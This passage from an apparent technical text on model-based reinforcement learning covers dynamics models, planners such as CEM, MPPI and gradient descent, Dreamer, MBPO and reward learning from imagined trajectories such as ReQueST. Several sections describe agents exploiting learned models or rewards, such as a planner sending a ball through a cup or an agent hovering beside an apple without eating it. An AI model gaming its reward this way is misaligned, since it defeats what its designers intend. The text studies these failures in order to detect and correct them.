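Most recent dynamics models predict the change in state and add it to the current state, because a small percentage error in predicting the next state directly can be as large as the change itself. For example, if a joint at an angle of 1 radian moves by 0.01 radians in one step, a 1% error in the predicted next angle is about 0.01 radians, while a 1% error in the predicted change is only 0.0001 radians.

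Lutter and colleagues observe that speeds are usually about ten times larger than positions, so a plain squared error makes the network fit the speeds at the expense of the positions. Dividing each squared error by the variance of its variable corrects this.

With a one-step loss, every prediction in training starts from a real state, but a planner feeds the network its own predictions. A *multi-step loss* trains the network under the same conditions:

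loss = (1/H) Σ ‖ŝᵢ − sᵢ‖² for i = 1 to H, where ŝ₀ = s₀ and ŝᵢ₊₁ = ŝᵢ + f(ŝᵢ, aᵢ)

The network f predicts the change in state, s is the recorded state and ŝ is the predicted state. In the experiments by Lutter and colleagues, an H of three to five steps worked best, although the planner typically planned 50 or more steps ahead. Increasing H further kept reducing the prediction error but lowered the reward that plans earned on two of the tasks. Researchers call this objective mismatch, meaning that the model with the lower error is not always better for planning. A longer H also takes more computation, since the network must run H times for each update.

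Long rollouts can also drift into impossible states. For example, if the state contains the sine and cosine of an angle, their squares must add up to 1, but a network's predictions may not satisfy this constraint. Adding a little noise to the inputs during training trains the network to return to possible states. In a task where the agent must swing a ball on a string into a cup, models with probabilistic outputs failed without this noise, but too much noise sharply reduced the reward.

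### PETS and two kinds of uncertainty

A prediction can be uncertain because the environment is noisy. For example, the cup may slide 18 mm after one push and 22 mm after an identical one. This is *aleatoric* uncertainty. A prediction can also be uncertain because the model was trained on too little data. This is *epistemic* uncertainty, and it is the only one of the two that more data reduces.

Chua, Calandra and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, designed an algorithm that represents both. Its name is PETS, for probabilistic ensembles with trajectory sampling. To capture noise, each network outputs a bell curve with a mean μ and a variance σ² instead of a single prediction. For one state variable, the loss is

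loss = (s′ − μ)² / σ² + log σ²

If the mean is wrong by 2 mm, the loss is 4.0 for a σ of 1 mm, 2.4 for 2 mm and 3.0 for 4 mm. The loss is lowest when σ matches the network's typical error, so it penalises both overconfidence and underconfidence.

To estimate uncertainty due to limited data, PETS trains five networks, each on its own random resample of the stored transitions, in which some transitions appear several times and others not at all. Their predictions agree where data are plentiful and tend to disagree elsewhere. A single network's σ cannot measure this uncertainty, because it can take any value outside the training data. Chua and colleagues saw σ fall to zero or become extremely large there, and they limited it to the range found in training.

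The algorithm then works as follows.

1. The agent takes random actions for one trial and stores the transitions.
2. The five networks train on the stored data.
3. At the current state, a planner proposes action sequences. PETS uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), which samples sequences, keeps the best, refits its sampling distribution to them and repeats.
4. For each sequence, PETS creates 20 *particles*, which are copies of the current state, and assigns each one to a network. At every step, a particle moves to a state drawn at random from its network's bell curve.
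5. PETS adds up the rewards along each particle's path and averages the totals. CEM uses these averages to choose the best sequences.
6. The agent executes only the first action of the best sequence, stores the result and plans again from the new state. This is model predictive control (MPC).
7. After each trial, the networks train again on all the data.

The particles carry both kinds of uncertainty through the rollout. Suppose two particles that follow network A end with the cup at 9 and 11 mm, and two that follow network B end with it at 29 and 31 mm. The variance within each network is 1, which measures noise. The networks' averages are 10 and 30 mm, so the variance between them is 100, which measures ignorance. The two add up to the total variance of 101. Another push could show which network is right. If each network had one particle end at 10 mm and the other at 30 mm, all the variance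 would be noise, and an agent that explored there would learn nothing.

This calculation requires each particle to keep the same network throughout its rollout. Chua and colleagues prefer this for separating the two kinds of uncertainty, because the real dynamics do not change between steps. They also tested a version in which particles switch networks randomly at every step, which prevents the differences between networks from building up in the same way.

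A learned reward changes only step 5, where r̂ replaces the hand-written formula that scores the particles. Averaging does not penalise uncertainty, so the planner can still choose a plan on which the networks disagree if its average score is high. A designer who wants caution has to add a penalty.

On the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, PETS matched two model-free algorithms while using 8 times fewer environment steps than one and 125 times fewer than the other. Ensembles of probabilistic networks performed best on three of four tasks, and single deterministic networks performed worst. The method of moving particles made little difference. These tests used known rewards, so they show how efficiently PETS learns the dynamics but not how errors in r̂ affect it.

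Some of these choices are optional. Lutter and colleagues found that networks without probabilistic outputs did as well or better if they used a multi-step loss and an ensemble. For these networks, the ensemble doubled the reward in the ball-and-cup task and added at most 20% in other tasks. Using more than five networks helped little, and the compute needed for training and planning rises in proportion to their number. Probabilistic outputs are more useful when the environment is noisy. When Chua and colleagues added random noise to a simulated robot's actions, the probabilistic ensembles performed better and more consistently.

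### Using or correcting a hand-written simulator

Lutter and colleagues also planned in the simulator that had generated their data. Planning with the learned models earned slightly less reward than planning with the simulator on four of the five systems. On the fifth, a simulated humanoid, every learned model failed. A simulator is therefore the better choice if it is accurate and fast enough for planning. A learned model is better when the physics is hard to write down, as with the cloth that robots folded using visual foresight.

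Many simulators are nearly right, and correcting one usually takes less data than learning a dynamics model from scratch. The simplest correction is to adjust the simulator's physical parameters. If the real cup slides 26 mm where the simulator predicts 20 mm, lowering the friction coefficient by 23% removes the difference. A few recorded pushes may be enough, and the corrected simulator still prevents the gripper from passing through the cup.

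No friction coefficient can represent something that the equations leave out, such as slack in the gears. A network g can learn the remaining error:

s′ = f_sim(s, a) + g(s, a)

The network learns the correction g from the difference between recorded and simulated next states. If training also keeps g small where data are scarce, predictions there stay close to the simulator's. But the correction can also make a prediction physically impossible. If g has learned on an open table that the cup slides 6 mm further than the simulator predicts, the corrected prediction may place a cup that stands against a wall 6 mm inside the wall.

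### What "high-fidelity" should mean

For planning, a high-fidelity model is one that is accurate for the actions the planner chooses, over the planning horizon, in the quantities that the reward model reads. An average error over recorded data can miss all three. He and colleagues used a more suitable measure for MuZero, which compares the return of an action sequence in the environment with its return in the model. With a learned reward, it becomes

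error = | Σ γᵏ r̂(sₖ, aₖ) − Σ γᵏ r̂(ŝₖ, aₖ) |

Here s is the real state and ŝ is the predicted state. The planner chooses the actions, and both sums run over the planning horizon. Both use the same r̂, so the difference between them comes from the dynamics model alone. The team has to repeat the test when r̂ changes, because the new r̂ may depend on a quantity that the old one didn't.

The ball-and-cup task shows why a model's usefulness for planning differs from its ordinary accuracy. The learned models of Lutter and colleagues reproduced collisions between ball and cup when they followed a given action sequence, but the planner found actions that made the predicted ball pass through the bottom of the cup. Planning with a model that used coarse time steps earned a high reward even though the model's squared error was ten times that of models with finer steps. The ball's exact path after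 a bounce hardly matters in this task, as long as the ball cannot pass through the cup.

Sharp video can be misleading in the same way. Suppose a camera image has 128 × 128 pixels, and a marble that the arm must not touch covers 16 of them. The marble differs from the table by 0.5 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. A predicted frame that is perfect except for the missing marble has a mean squared error of 16 × 0.25 / 16,384 ≈ 0.00024. A frame that shows the marble but is 0.02 too bright everywhere has an error of 0.0004. The frame without the marble has the lower loss, and a person judging the video by its looks might also rate it higher. A planner using that model would send the gripper through the marble's position.

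If each pixel covers 2 mm, shifting a gripper by one pixel can determine whether it touches a cup, and so whether the next second of video shows the cup standing or falling. Both videos can look equally realistic, so it is worth checking when contact occurs and where small objects are, as well as the error over the whole image.

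## Optimising trajectories and policies inside the model

A team with a dynamics model T̂ and a reward model r̂ can use them to plan at every decision or to train a policy beforehand. These methods differ in how much computation they need and how quickly they adapt to a new reward.

### Random shooting and the cross-entropy method

*Random shooting* samples, say, 500 action sequences, runs each one through T̂, adds up r̂ along each imagined rollout and keeps the sequence with the highest total. It takes a few lines of code and needs only predictions from the models. But random samples rarely land near a good plan when the plan contains many numbers. If one number has to fall within the best tenth of its range, one sample in ten succeeds. With three such numbers, one in a thousand does, and a 30-step plan for seven joints contains 210. Random shooting suits short plans with one or two controls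 and is a useful baseline for more complicated planners.

The cross-entropy method (CEM), the planner in PETS, uses each round of samples to decide where to sample next. *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* (2025) describes a version that samples action sequences by drawing each action from a bell curve with its own mean and spread. After each round, the planner recalculates the means and spreads from the K best sequences, known as the elites.

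Suppose the state is a single number x, which starts at 0. An action a moves it to x′ = x + a, and the reward is −(x′ − 1)². The best action is 1, which the planner has to find by sampling.

| Sampled action | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −4 | −2.25 | −1 | −0.25 | −0.04 |

The top two actions are 0.5 and 1.2, so the new mean is 0.85 and the new standard deviation is 0.35, compared with 0.04 and 0.77 for the five samples. One iteration has moved the search most of the way to 1 and more than halved its spread. An action of 0.85 would score −0.02, better than any of the five samples. If the next five samples were 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.05 and 1.3, the elites would be 0.9 and 1.05, and the mean would move to 0.98.

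The shrinking spread can also end the search too early. If the first elites had been −0.5 and −0.4, the standard deviation would have dropped to 0.05, and the next samples would all have been far from 1. Setting a minimum spread and keeping more elites reduces this risk.

The 2025 procedure returns the final mean for execution, while the one in *Bilinear World Models* (2026) returns the best sequence found during the search. If half the elites take the gripper past the cup on the left and half on the right, their mean goes through the cup. Returning the best sequence avoids this, but the sequence with the highest score among thousands is more likely to be one that the models have overestimated.

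CEM is a sensible default when the motion involves contact. It uses only the candidate plans' scores, so sudden jumps in the predicted motion do no harm, and r̂ can be any program that returns a number. According to *Manufacturing Differential Sparsity* (2026), sampling planners are often preferred to gradient methods for navigation and contact-rich manipulation because they perform better there. People can also compare clips taken from the candidate plans.

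### Path-integral sampling

Model predictive path integral control (MPPI) uses all the samples instead of discarding the worst. *WestWorld* (2026) applies it to walking robots with a learned dynamics model. The planner adds random noise to its current plan N times, runs the N variants through the model, and replaces the plan with their weighted average:

new plan = Σ wᵢ aᵢ / Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ = exp(Rᵢ / λ)

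Here aᵢ is a sampled sequence, Rᵢ is its predicted return, and the temperature λ sets how much weight the best samples get in the average. For the five samples in the table, λ = 1 gives a new action of 0.66 and λ = 0.1 gives 1.12. A very low temperature would give the best sample, 1.2, and a very high one would give the plain average, 0.04.

This matters when the reward is learned, because comparisons do not fix its scale. If an updated r̂ gives the same ranking but scores ten times as large, λ = 1 behaves as λ = 0.1 did before. The team has to normalise the returns or retune λ after each update. CEM selects its elites by rank, so changing the scale does not affect it. But MPPI makes some use of every rollout, which helps when there are few samples and the returns vary smoothly.

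### Gradient descent through the models

If T̂ and r̂ are both neural networks, the planner can calculate how the predicted return changes with each action and adjust the actions to increase it. In the one-number example, the slope of the reward is −2(x + a − 1), which is 2 at a = 0. With a step size of 0.1, the action moves to 0.2, then to 0.36, and reaches 0.89 after ten steps.

In a longer plan, the effect of the first action on a reward k steps later is a product:

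∂r̂/∂a₀ = ∂r̂/∂s_k · ∂s_k/∂s_(k−1) · … · ∂s₂/∂s₁ · ∂s₁/∂a₀

For k = 30, the product contains 29 factors that link one state to the next. If each factor is 1.2, together they multiply the gradient by about 200, and if each is 0.8, they multiply it by about 0.0015. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) compared such gradients on a pendulum task. Gradients from the true simulator behaved reasonably, but the variance of gradients from a learned model rose significantly with the planning horizon.

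Gradient planning can also get stuck. It cannot take a plan that passes the cup on the left and change it in small steps into one that passes on the right, because the plans in between hit the cup. If r̂ gives almost the same score to every plan near the starting one, the gradient is close to zero and the plan hardly changes. A wide spread of random samples might still find a better plan.

Calculating a gradient requires a backward pass through the models, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass. *World-Model Gradient Refinement in CEM* (2026) therefore counts one gradient as three rollouts. By that measure, *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives its planners equal budgets: 9,000 rollouts per decision for CEM and MPPI, and 3,000 forward and 3,000 backward passes for gradient descent. Planners with equal budgets can still differ in speed. In *World-Model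 Gradient Refinement in CEM*, with a budget of 993 rollouts each, plain CEM took 8 ms per decision and the version with gradient steps took 41 ms, because the gradient steps have to run one after another.

Gradients are most attractive when there are many controls, the predicted motion is smooth, and a good first plan is available.

### What each decision costs

For a sampling planner, the amount of computation is a simple product:

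model steps per decision = sequences × iterations × planning horizon

Evaluating 500 sequences of 30 steps in each of 5 iterations takes 75,000 model steps per decision. The robot arm makes 20 decisions a second, so it needs 1.5 million model steps a second. *Joint World Action Models through Differentiable Trajectory Optimization* (2026) also compares planners by the number of model steps, since elapsed time depends on the hardware.

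*Batching* makes such numbers feasible. A GPU can advance all 500 sequences by one step in a single pass, but the 30 steps and the 5 iterations must run in order, so each decision needs 150 consecutive passes. If a pass takes 0.2 ms, the decision takes 30 ms and fits into the arm's 50 ms. If a pass takes 1 ms, the decision takes 150 ms and the arm has to slow down. Until the GPU is full, adding sequences adds little time, but doubling the horizon doubles the time.

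With model predictive control (MPC), the planner repeats this computation at every decision, but each new plan starts from an observed state, so prediction errors in the last plan do not carry over. The arm could instead execute the first five actions of each plan, which would cut the computation to a fifth. But it would then move for a quarter of a second without reacting, and the cup might slide in that time.

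A *warm start* is a safer way to reduce computation. The planner shifts the previous plan forward by one step and uses it as the starting mean, so 29 of the 30 actions already have reasonable values. If two iterations are then enough, planning takes 30,000 model steps instead of 75,000.

The planner can also shorten its horizon and add a *terminal value function* V̂, a network that estimates the return beyond the end of the plan:

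score = r̂(s₀, a₀) + γ r̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γᴴ V̂(s_H)

Without V̂, a three-step plan would not account for a handle 20 steps away. TD-MPC2, a model-based agent for continuous control, combines all these ways of reducing computation. Spieler and Behnke list its standard settings as MPPI in a latent state space with 512 sequences, 6 iterations and a horizon of only 3 steps. A trained policy generates 24 of the sequences, and the search starts from the previous solution. Each decision takes 9,216 model steps in 18 consecutive passes.

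The short horizon makes the planner depend heavily on V̂. If γ is 0.99 and the reward is constant, the first three steps account for 3% of the return and V̂ for the other 97%. But V̂ is not always accurate. Spieler and Behnke trained TD-MPC2 to make a simulated dog with 38 controls run, and found that it overestimated values early in training and underestimated them at the end.

### Dream-MPC

Spieler and Behnke designed Dream-MPC to replace most of TD-MPC2's samples with gradients. At each decision, a trained policy generates five three-step plans, with a small contribution from the previous plan. The planner improves each plan with a single gradient step and executes the first action of the best. It also subtracts a penalty for differences between several value networks' estimates of a plan.

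Dream-MPC uses 15 model evaluations per decision, compared with 9,216 for MPPI. Yet on Acrobot Swingup, a task with one control, a decision took 18.2 ms with Dream-MPC and 18.8 ms with MPPI on the same GPU. MPPI runs its 512 sequences in parallel, and the evaluation count doesn't include the time Dream-MPC spends on its backward pass. The smaller count may matter more on a robot's onboard computer, which can run less in parallel.

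The researchers tested the planner on 24 simulated tasks from three benchmarks, with three training runs per task. They used models from TD-MPC2 and from BMPC, a variant whose policy learns to imitate the planner.

| Model and benchmark | Policy alone | With MPPI | With Dream-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMPC, DeepMind Control | 706 | 711 | 725 |
| BMPC, HumanoidBench | 428 | 769 | 874 |
| BMPC, Meta-World | 0.83 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
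| TD-MPC2, DeepMind Control | 367 | 657 | 433 |
| TD-MPC2, HumanoidBench | 224 | 761 | 379 |
| TD-MPC2, Meta-World | 0.38 | 0.67 | 0.62 |

Dream-MPC beats MPPI when it starts from BMPC's strong policy but loses when it starts from TD-MPC2's weak one. On Meta-World, a set of robot manipulation tasks, BMPC's policy did slightly better without planning, though with three runs per task, the difference could easily be due to chance. Dream-MPC depends heavily on the policy's proposals. On a simulated humanoid running task, the BMPC version scored 531, and 496 without the gradient step. Without the policy's proposals it scored 7, even with 512 random starting plans and five gradient steps.

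Spieler and Behnke also checked for model exploitation by comparing predicted with actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, over three training runs with ten test episodes each. They plot the gap, call it "quite small", and suggest that the short horizon and constant replanning explain it. This evidence is encouraging but narrow, since Acrobot has only six state variables and one control. They acknowledge that the models for other tasks may be less accurate.

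### Training a policy on imagined rollouts

The Dreamer agents search less when they act because they have practised more beforehand. Their training loop works as follows.

1. Encode recorded observations as latent states.
2. From each of these states, let the policy act in the dynamics model for a fixed number of steps.
3. Score the imagined steps with the reward model, and use a value network to estimate the return beyond the last one.
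4. Train the value network to predict the resulting returns.
5. Make actions more likely if they led to a higher return than the value network predicted, and less likely if they led to a lower one.
6. Repeat with new rollouts.

The return in step 4 is a mixture:

Rₜ = rₜ + γ [ (1 − λ) V̂(sₜ₊₁) + λ Rₜ₊₁ ]

Here λ is a mixing weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to MPPI's temperature. At λ = 0, the target uses the value network's estimate after a single imagined step. Raising λ to 1 makes the target use every imagined reward up to the end of the rollout, which exposes it to more of the dynamics model's errors.

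*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) applied this approach to Minecraft. Its algorithm, Dreamer 3, was the first to find diamonds from scratch without human data. Finding one requires a long series of tools and materials, and takes experienced players about 20 minutes. Every agent trained on the game found diamonds within 100 million steps, but had to take those steps in the game itself rather than in the model.

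Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, removed that interaction by training their agent, Dreamer 4, entirely on recordings, which Murphy puts at 2,500 hours of people playing, with their mouse and keyboard actions. The researchers first trained a large network to predict the video from the actions. They then fine-tuned it to predict the players' actions and the rewards as well, which gave them a starting policy and a reward model. Finally, they trained the policy on imagined rollouts that started from recorded situations. Only the policy and value networks changed in this phase, and a penalty kept the policy close to the players' behaviour.

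Dreamer 4 was the first agent to learn to obtain diamonds in Minecraft, a task that takes more than 20,000 actions, without interacting with the game. It substantially outperformed OpenAI's earlier offline agent, VPT, with 100 times less data. For robots, the result suggests that a policy can improve well beyond its recordings before it runs on the hardware. However, the rewards came from the game's own records of events, which are much less ambiguous than human comparisons, so the experiment tests the dynamics model more than a learned reward. The model also needs four network passes for each frame, and Murphy notes that it is slower to sample from than earlier Dreamer models.

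### Short branches from real states

Dreamer's imagined rollouts begin from recorded data, so the dynamics model never has to simulate a task from its first step. Janner, Fu and colleagues argued for keeping such rollouts short in *When to Trust Your Model* (2019), which introduced model-based policy optimisation (MBPO). MBPO extends Sutton's Dyna, whose simulated rollouts last one step.

1. Train an ensemble of probabilistic networks, as in PETS, on the real transitions.
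2. Act in the environment with the current policy and store the results.
3. Pick many stored states at random. From each, run the current policy in the dynamics model for k steps.
4. Store the imagined transitions, and train the policy on them with soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard off-policy algorithm.
5. Repeat.

If the gripper's predicted position drifts by one millimetre a step, a five-step branch ends only five millimetres off, and the next branch starts again from a real state. The policy can still learn tasks much longer than k steps, because SAC's value function passes information about later rewards back from one branch to another.

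Janner and colleagues derived a lower bound on the policy's true return. Let ε_π measure how far the policy has moved from the one that collected the data, and let ε_m be the model's error under the new policy. Both are differences between probabilities, from 0 to 1. The true return is at least the return estimated from the branches minus a penalty, which simplifies to

penalty = 2 r_max / (1 − γ) × [ γᵏ ε_π / (1 − γ) + k ε_m ]

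where r_max is the largest possible reward. The first term arises because the branches start from states that the old policy visited. It shrinks as the branches get longer and the new policy has more time to move away from those states. The second term adds the model's error once for every imagined step.

Lengthening a branch from k to k + 1 steps removes γᵏ ε_π from the bracket and adds ε_m, which improves the bound only if γᵏ ε_π is larger than ε_m. With γ = 0.99 and ε_π = 0.10, the best length is 69 steps if the model's error is 0.05, 11 steps if it is 0.09, 6 steps if it is 0.095, and zero if it is 0.10 or more. Short branches therefore give the best bound when the model's error is only slightly smaller than the change in policy.

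The model's error under a policy that has not yet acted is unknown. The first version of the bound assumes a worst case, the error on the old data plus 2ε_π. That is always larger than ε_π, so the best branch length is always zero, which means not using the model at all. Janner and colleagues then measured how the error grew as a policy moved away from its data. It grew more slowly when the model had more data, which justified a smaller estimate and branches longer than zero. Their argument for short branches therefore depends partly on these measurements, and the bound does not guarantee that MBPO works.

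In 2019, MBPO learned from fewer real steps than earlier model-based methods and matched the final performance of the best model-free ones. Those scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the branching method is still used. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* reports that once the model is reliable enough, the policy's training data often contains 5 to 20 times as many imagined transitions as real ones. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) replaces the fixed branching scheme with one that adapts to where the model seems reliable.

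MBPO reduces environment interaction but requires more computation. *Maximum Entropy Model Rollouts* (2020) reports that it needs 2.5 to 5 times as many policy updates as SAC alone, plus a large number of model rollouts. MBPO is a good choice when real steps are slow and the robot will keep collecting data. It is less suitable when a new reward requires very different behaviour, because a five-step branch cannot get more than five steps away from a state the robot has already visited.

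### AcceRL and learned success predictors

AcceRL, the robot-training system by Lu and colleagues, applies short branches to a vision-language-action model built on a language model with 7 billion parameters. The world model predicts the next camera image, and a separate classifier looks at the predicted image and estimates the probability that the task has succeeded. The reward for a step is the change in that probability:

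r̂ = P(success | next image) − P(success | current image)

If the estimates along a branch are 0.30, 0.45 and 0.40, the rewards are the changes between them, 0.15 and −0.05. These rewards add up to 0.10, the difference between the last estimate and the first, so the robot gains nothing by moving back and forth between two promising positions. The robot also receives feedback at every step instead of only when it completes the task.

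The main experiment used the simulated manipulation tasks of LIBERO-Spatial, with branches only two steps long. The policy started from a checkpoint trained on a limited number of demonstrations and then trained on imagined data, while the world model and classifier kept learning from new real trajectories. The 200-fold reduction in new environment steps comes from this experiment. Lu and colleagues read that factor off the gap between the learning curves with and without the world model, so it is approximate. They also report the number of pretraining trajectories inconsistently, as 1,000 in the abstract and 2,000 in the experiments section.

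All of AcceRL's experiments were in simulation, and its classifier learned from the simulator's rewards, which lack the inconsistency of human judgements. Other projects come closer to real use. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes PlayWorld, in which reinforcement learning inside a learned simulator improved performance on real robots. It also reports that *World-Gymnast* (2026), which uses a video model for the dynamics and a vision-language model for the reward, outperformed both supervised fine-tuning and training in a software simulator.

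### When a trained policy is cheaper than planning

A trained policy needs one network pass per decision, so its cost is nearly all in the training. It uses less computation than a planner when

decisions before the next reward change > cost of retraining / cost of planning one decision

Suppose retraining takes 500,000 imagined steps, and each needs as much compute as 20 plain model steps because it also trains the policy and value networks. Retraining then needs as much compute as 10 million model steps. The 75,000-step planner uses that much in 133 decisions, or less than seven seconds of the arm's movement. TD-MPC2, with 9,216 steps per decision, reaches the same total after 54 seconds. A planner therefore needs less compute only if the reward changes every few seconds or the robot acts rarely, as when a team tries out a new r̂ on a handful of movements.

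*Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) replaced the search with a trained network that was 104 to 130 times faster per decision than CEM and about twice as fast as a gradient planner. It also tested 12 CEM settings across a 500-fold range of budgets, and none was both faster and more successful than the network in any of four environments.

Speed doesn't help if the policy performs poorly. On the DeepMind Control tasks, TD-MPC2's policy scored 367 by itself and 657 with planning, so dropping the planner would have lowered the score by nearly half.

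### What a change of reward invalidates

When new comparisons change r̂, some of these components remain valid and others do not.

| Component | After the reward changes |
|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Remains valid where it has enough data |
| Planner without a value function | Uses the new reward at the next decision |
| Warm start | Begins from a plan for the old reward, so the first search needs a wider spread |
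| Stored imagined transitions | States remain valid, but rewards need recomputing |
| Terminal value function | Needs retraining |
| Trained policy | Needs retraining |

TD-MPC2 and Dream-MPC are planners, but both rely on a value function and a policy trained on the old reward. Suppose the old V̂ is 8 for a position in front of the cup and 5 for one beside it, while the new reward is 0.5 higher per step beside the cup. Over three steps, the side gains 1.5 in reward, but the front keeps a discounted value advantage of 0.97 × (8 − 5) = 2.9. The planner therefore sends the gripper to the front, even though r̂ has changed.

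A team can avoid this by planning with a long horizon and no value function immediately after an update, then returning to the short-horizon planner once the value function and policy have been retrained on imagined rollouts. In the examples above, this raises the computation per decision about eightfold during retraining. It also works only if 30 steps are enough to reach something that the new reward scores differently.

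Like MuZero's hidden state, TD-MPC2's latent state may lack details that the new reward needs, because TD-MPC2 is not trained to reconstruct its observations. Dreamer 3 is less prone to this problem, since experiments that blocked different training signals showed that it relies mostly on reconstructing its observations. Dreamer 4 is designed so that its policy and reward networks can read the world model's internal state, but the task can influence the predicted video only through the actions. A new reward would require repeating the second and third phases of training, but not the first, in which the model learns how the game works.

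## Learning the reward from imagined trajectories

So far, people have judged clips of movements that the arm really made. The arm had to tip a cup before anyone could judge a clip of it doing so. An imagined rollout can show the same accident before it happens, and the team can choose which situations to show. The dynamics model then helps with labelling as well as optimisation.

This requires a model whose predictions people can watch. A model that predicts camera images supplies video directly, and a program can draw the arm and the cup from predicted joint angles and positions. The latent states of MuZero and TD-MPC2 are less suitable because neither program learns to turn them into images.

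### ReQueST

In *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019) proposed ReQueST ("reward query synthesis via trajectory optimization"), in which a *query* is a trajectory for a person to label.

1. Collect transitions without any human feedback, and train a dynamics model and a model of starting states on them. Together, the two models give every trajectory τ a probability p(τ).
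2. Search for imagined trajectories that would make informative queries.
3. Ask a user to label each step of a query as good, unsafe or neutral.
4. Retrain the reward model on all the labels. Repeat from step 2 until the user is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
5. Let a planner act in the real environment, using MPC with both models.

The reward model is an ensemble of four classifiers. They predict the probability of each label, and each label has a fixed reward:

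r̂ = P(good) · R_good + P(unsafe) · R_unsafe + P(neutral) · R_neutral

In the navigation task below, the three rewards are 1, −10 and 0. A step that is good with probability 0.6 and unsafe with probability 0.1 therefore scores 0.6 − 1.0 = −0.4, so the planner avoids it.

Ideally, the search would find the query whose label improves the final agent most. Finding that query would mean retraining the reward model and planning again for every possible label, which takes far too much computation. ReQueST therefore generates four types of query, each with its own simpler score J(τ).

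| Query type | J(τ) is high when | Purpose of the label |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | the four classifiers disagree | settle cases that the reward model cannot judge |
| High reward | the predicted return is high | expose reward hacking |
| Low reward | the predicted return is low | add examples of unsafe behaviour |
| Novel | the states are far from those already labelled | cover more of the possible behaviour |

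High-reward queries show people what the planner would do under the current r̂. If r̂ gives a high score to hovering beside the cup's handle, a clip of hovering appears as a query, and a person can mark it neutral before the arm does it.

A search that only maximised J might produce nonsense, so the full objective also rewards realism:

τ_query = the trajectory that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

Suppose the gripper brushes the cup's rim in one imagined clip, with J = 2 and log p = −10. In another, it passes through the cup, with J = 5 and log p = −40, so that clip is about ten trillion times less likely. With λ = 0, the search picks the impossible clip because it has the higher J. With λ = 0.2, J + λ log p is 0 for the realistic clip and −3 for the impossible one, so the search picks the realistic clip. The choice changes at λ = 0.1.

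### Navigation and car racing with simulated users

Reddy and colleagues tested the method with programs that labelled each step correctly. In the navigation task, an agent must cross a square to a goal region while avoiding a trap. During training it starts in the lower left corner, far from the trap. In the test it starts in the upper right corner, with the trap between it and the goal.

Two baselines used real trajectories from the training environment as queries. One collected them by maximising the current r̂, as in Christiano and colleagues' method, and the other by acting randomly. Both rarely came near the trap, so their reward models learned nothing about it. Their agents never completed the test and ran into the trap in 75% of attempts. Reddy and colleagues report that ReQueST's reward model recognised every unsafe state, and its agent never entered one.

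The high-reward queries also exposed a mistake in the reward model. The first demonstrations moved up and to the right to reach the goal, and the model extrapolated from them, predicting even higher reward further in that direction. The early high-reward queries were therefore in the upper right corner, beyond the goal. After the simulated user labelled them neutral, later queries moved into the goal region.

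The task favours ReQueST, however, because the researchers designed the difference between training and test so that λ = 0 should work and queries restricted to realistic movements should fail. When they instead tested the agents from the same start as in training, ReQueST did no better than the baselines, and sometimes did worse. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that labels are most useful for states the current policy visits. Asking a person to label unusual trajectories is worth their time mainly if the agent will later face situations that are also out of the ordinary.

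In Car Racing, a video game seen from above, the opposite setting worked best. The states are images, and even high values of λ produced incomprehensible queries. The researchers therefore started each query from a real image and restricted the search to trajectories the dynamics model could generate from it, a setting they call λ = ∞. Queries chosen for high reward then showed the car following the road round a bend, and those chosen for low reward showed it leaving the road as fast as possible. Queries chosen for uncertainty showed it slowing down at the edge, and those chosen for novelty showed it standing still.

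ReQueST earned more true reward than both baselines, mostly because the baselines' queries were too similar to each other and contained few unsafe states. It also beat random rollouts from the same dynamics model, so searching for queries helped. In Car Racing, leaving out low-reward queries reduced performance most, while in navigation only the uncertain queries were necessary. A team that doesn't know in advance which type of query matters therefore has a reason to use all four, although each comparison used only three random seeds.

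### ReQueST with human contractors

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the approach with real people in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*. Their agent sees a simulated 3D arena in first-person images of 96 × 72 pixels. It has to collect three apples, one of them behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button. One version of the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge.

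Twenty contractors first explored the arena for eight hours each. They were told to visit as many places as possible, including the edges, and to look at things from different angles, without falling off. This produced 15,000 trajectories, or about 10 million frames, and the dynamics model learned from these to predict video. Its loss covered predictions up to 150 steps ahead, because people cannot judge a clip that becomes incoherent after a second.

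The feedback took the form of *reward sketches*. A contractor watched a 50-step imagined clip and drew a curve with the mouse to show how good each moment was, from −1 to 1. The curve rose as the agent approached an apple and dropped to −1 near the edge. There were two rounds:

- In the first round, a contractor sketched rewards for 500 clips of random actions. This took 8 hours.
- In the second round, the researchers used gradients through the reward and dynamics models to find 100 clips with a high predicted reward and 100 with a low one. Sketching these took 2 hours.

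The total of 10 hours is approximate. The paper also gives about 90 seconds per sketch, and at that rate 700 sketches would take 17.5 hours. Either way, exploration took far longer than feedback. Exploration has to be repeated only if the dynamics change or a new task needs situations that nobody has recorded. Five behaviours in the same arena would take 160 + 5 × 10 = 210 person-hours with a shared dynamics model, but 850 if the team started again each time. The difference in computation is even larger. Training the dynamics model took about two weeks on eight GPUs, and training a reward model took about an hour on one.

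The planner uses random shooting, which needs no training when the reward changes. It compares 128 action sequences of 100 steps with a discount factor of 0.99, and the agent executes the first 50 actions of the best one before planning again. Random sampling works here because each sequence turns one way for a random number of steps and then goes forward. The search is still slow. A 900-step episode took about 15 minutes with 50 machines in parallel, while a contractor played one in about 15 seconds.

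### The reward bonus

The sketched reward was highest right next to an apple and fell to zero once the apple was gone, so the best policy was to stand beside an apple and never eat it. Rahtz and colleagues therefore added a hand-written bonus of 100 points, which the agent received when the predicted reward reached 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or less within 15 steps. This pattern normally means the agent has walked up to an apple and eaten it.

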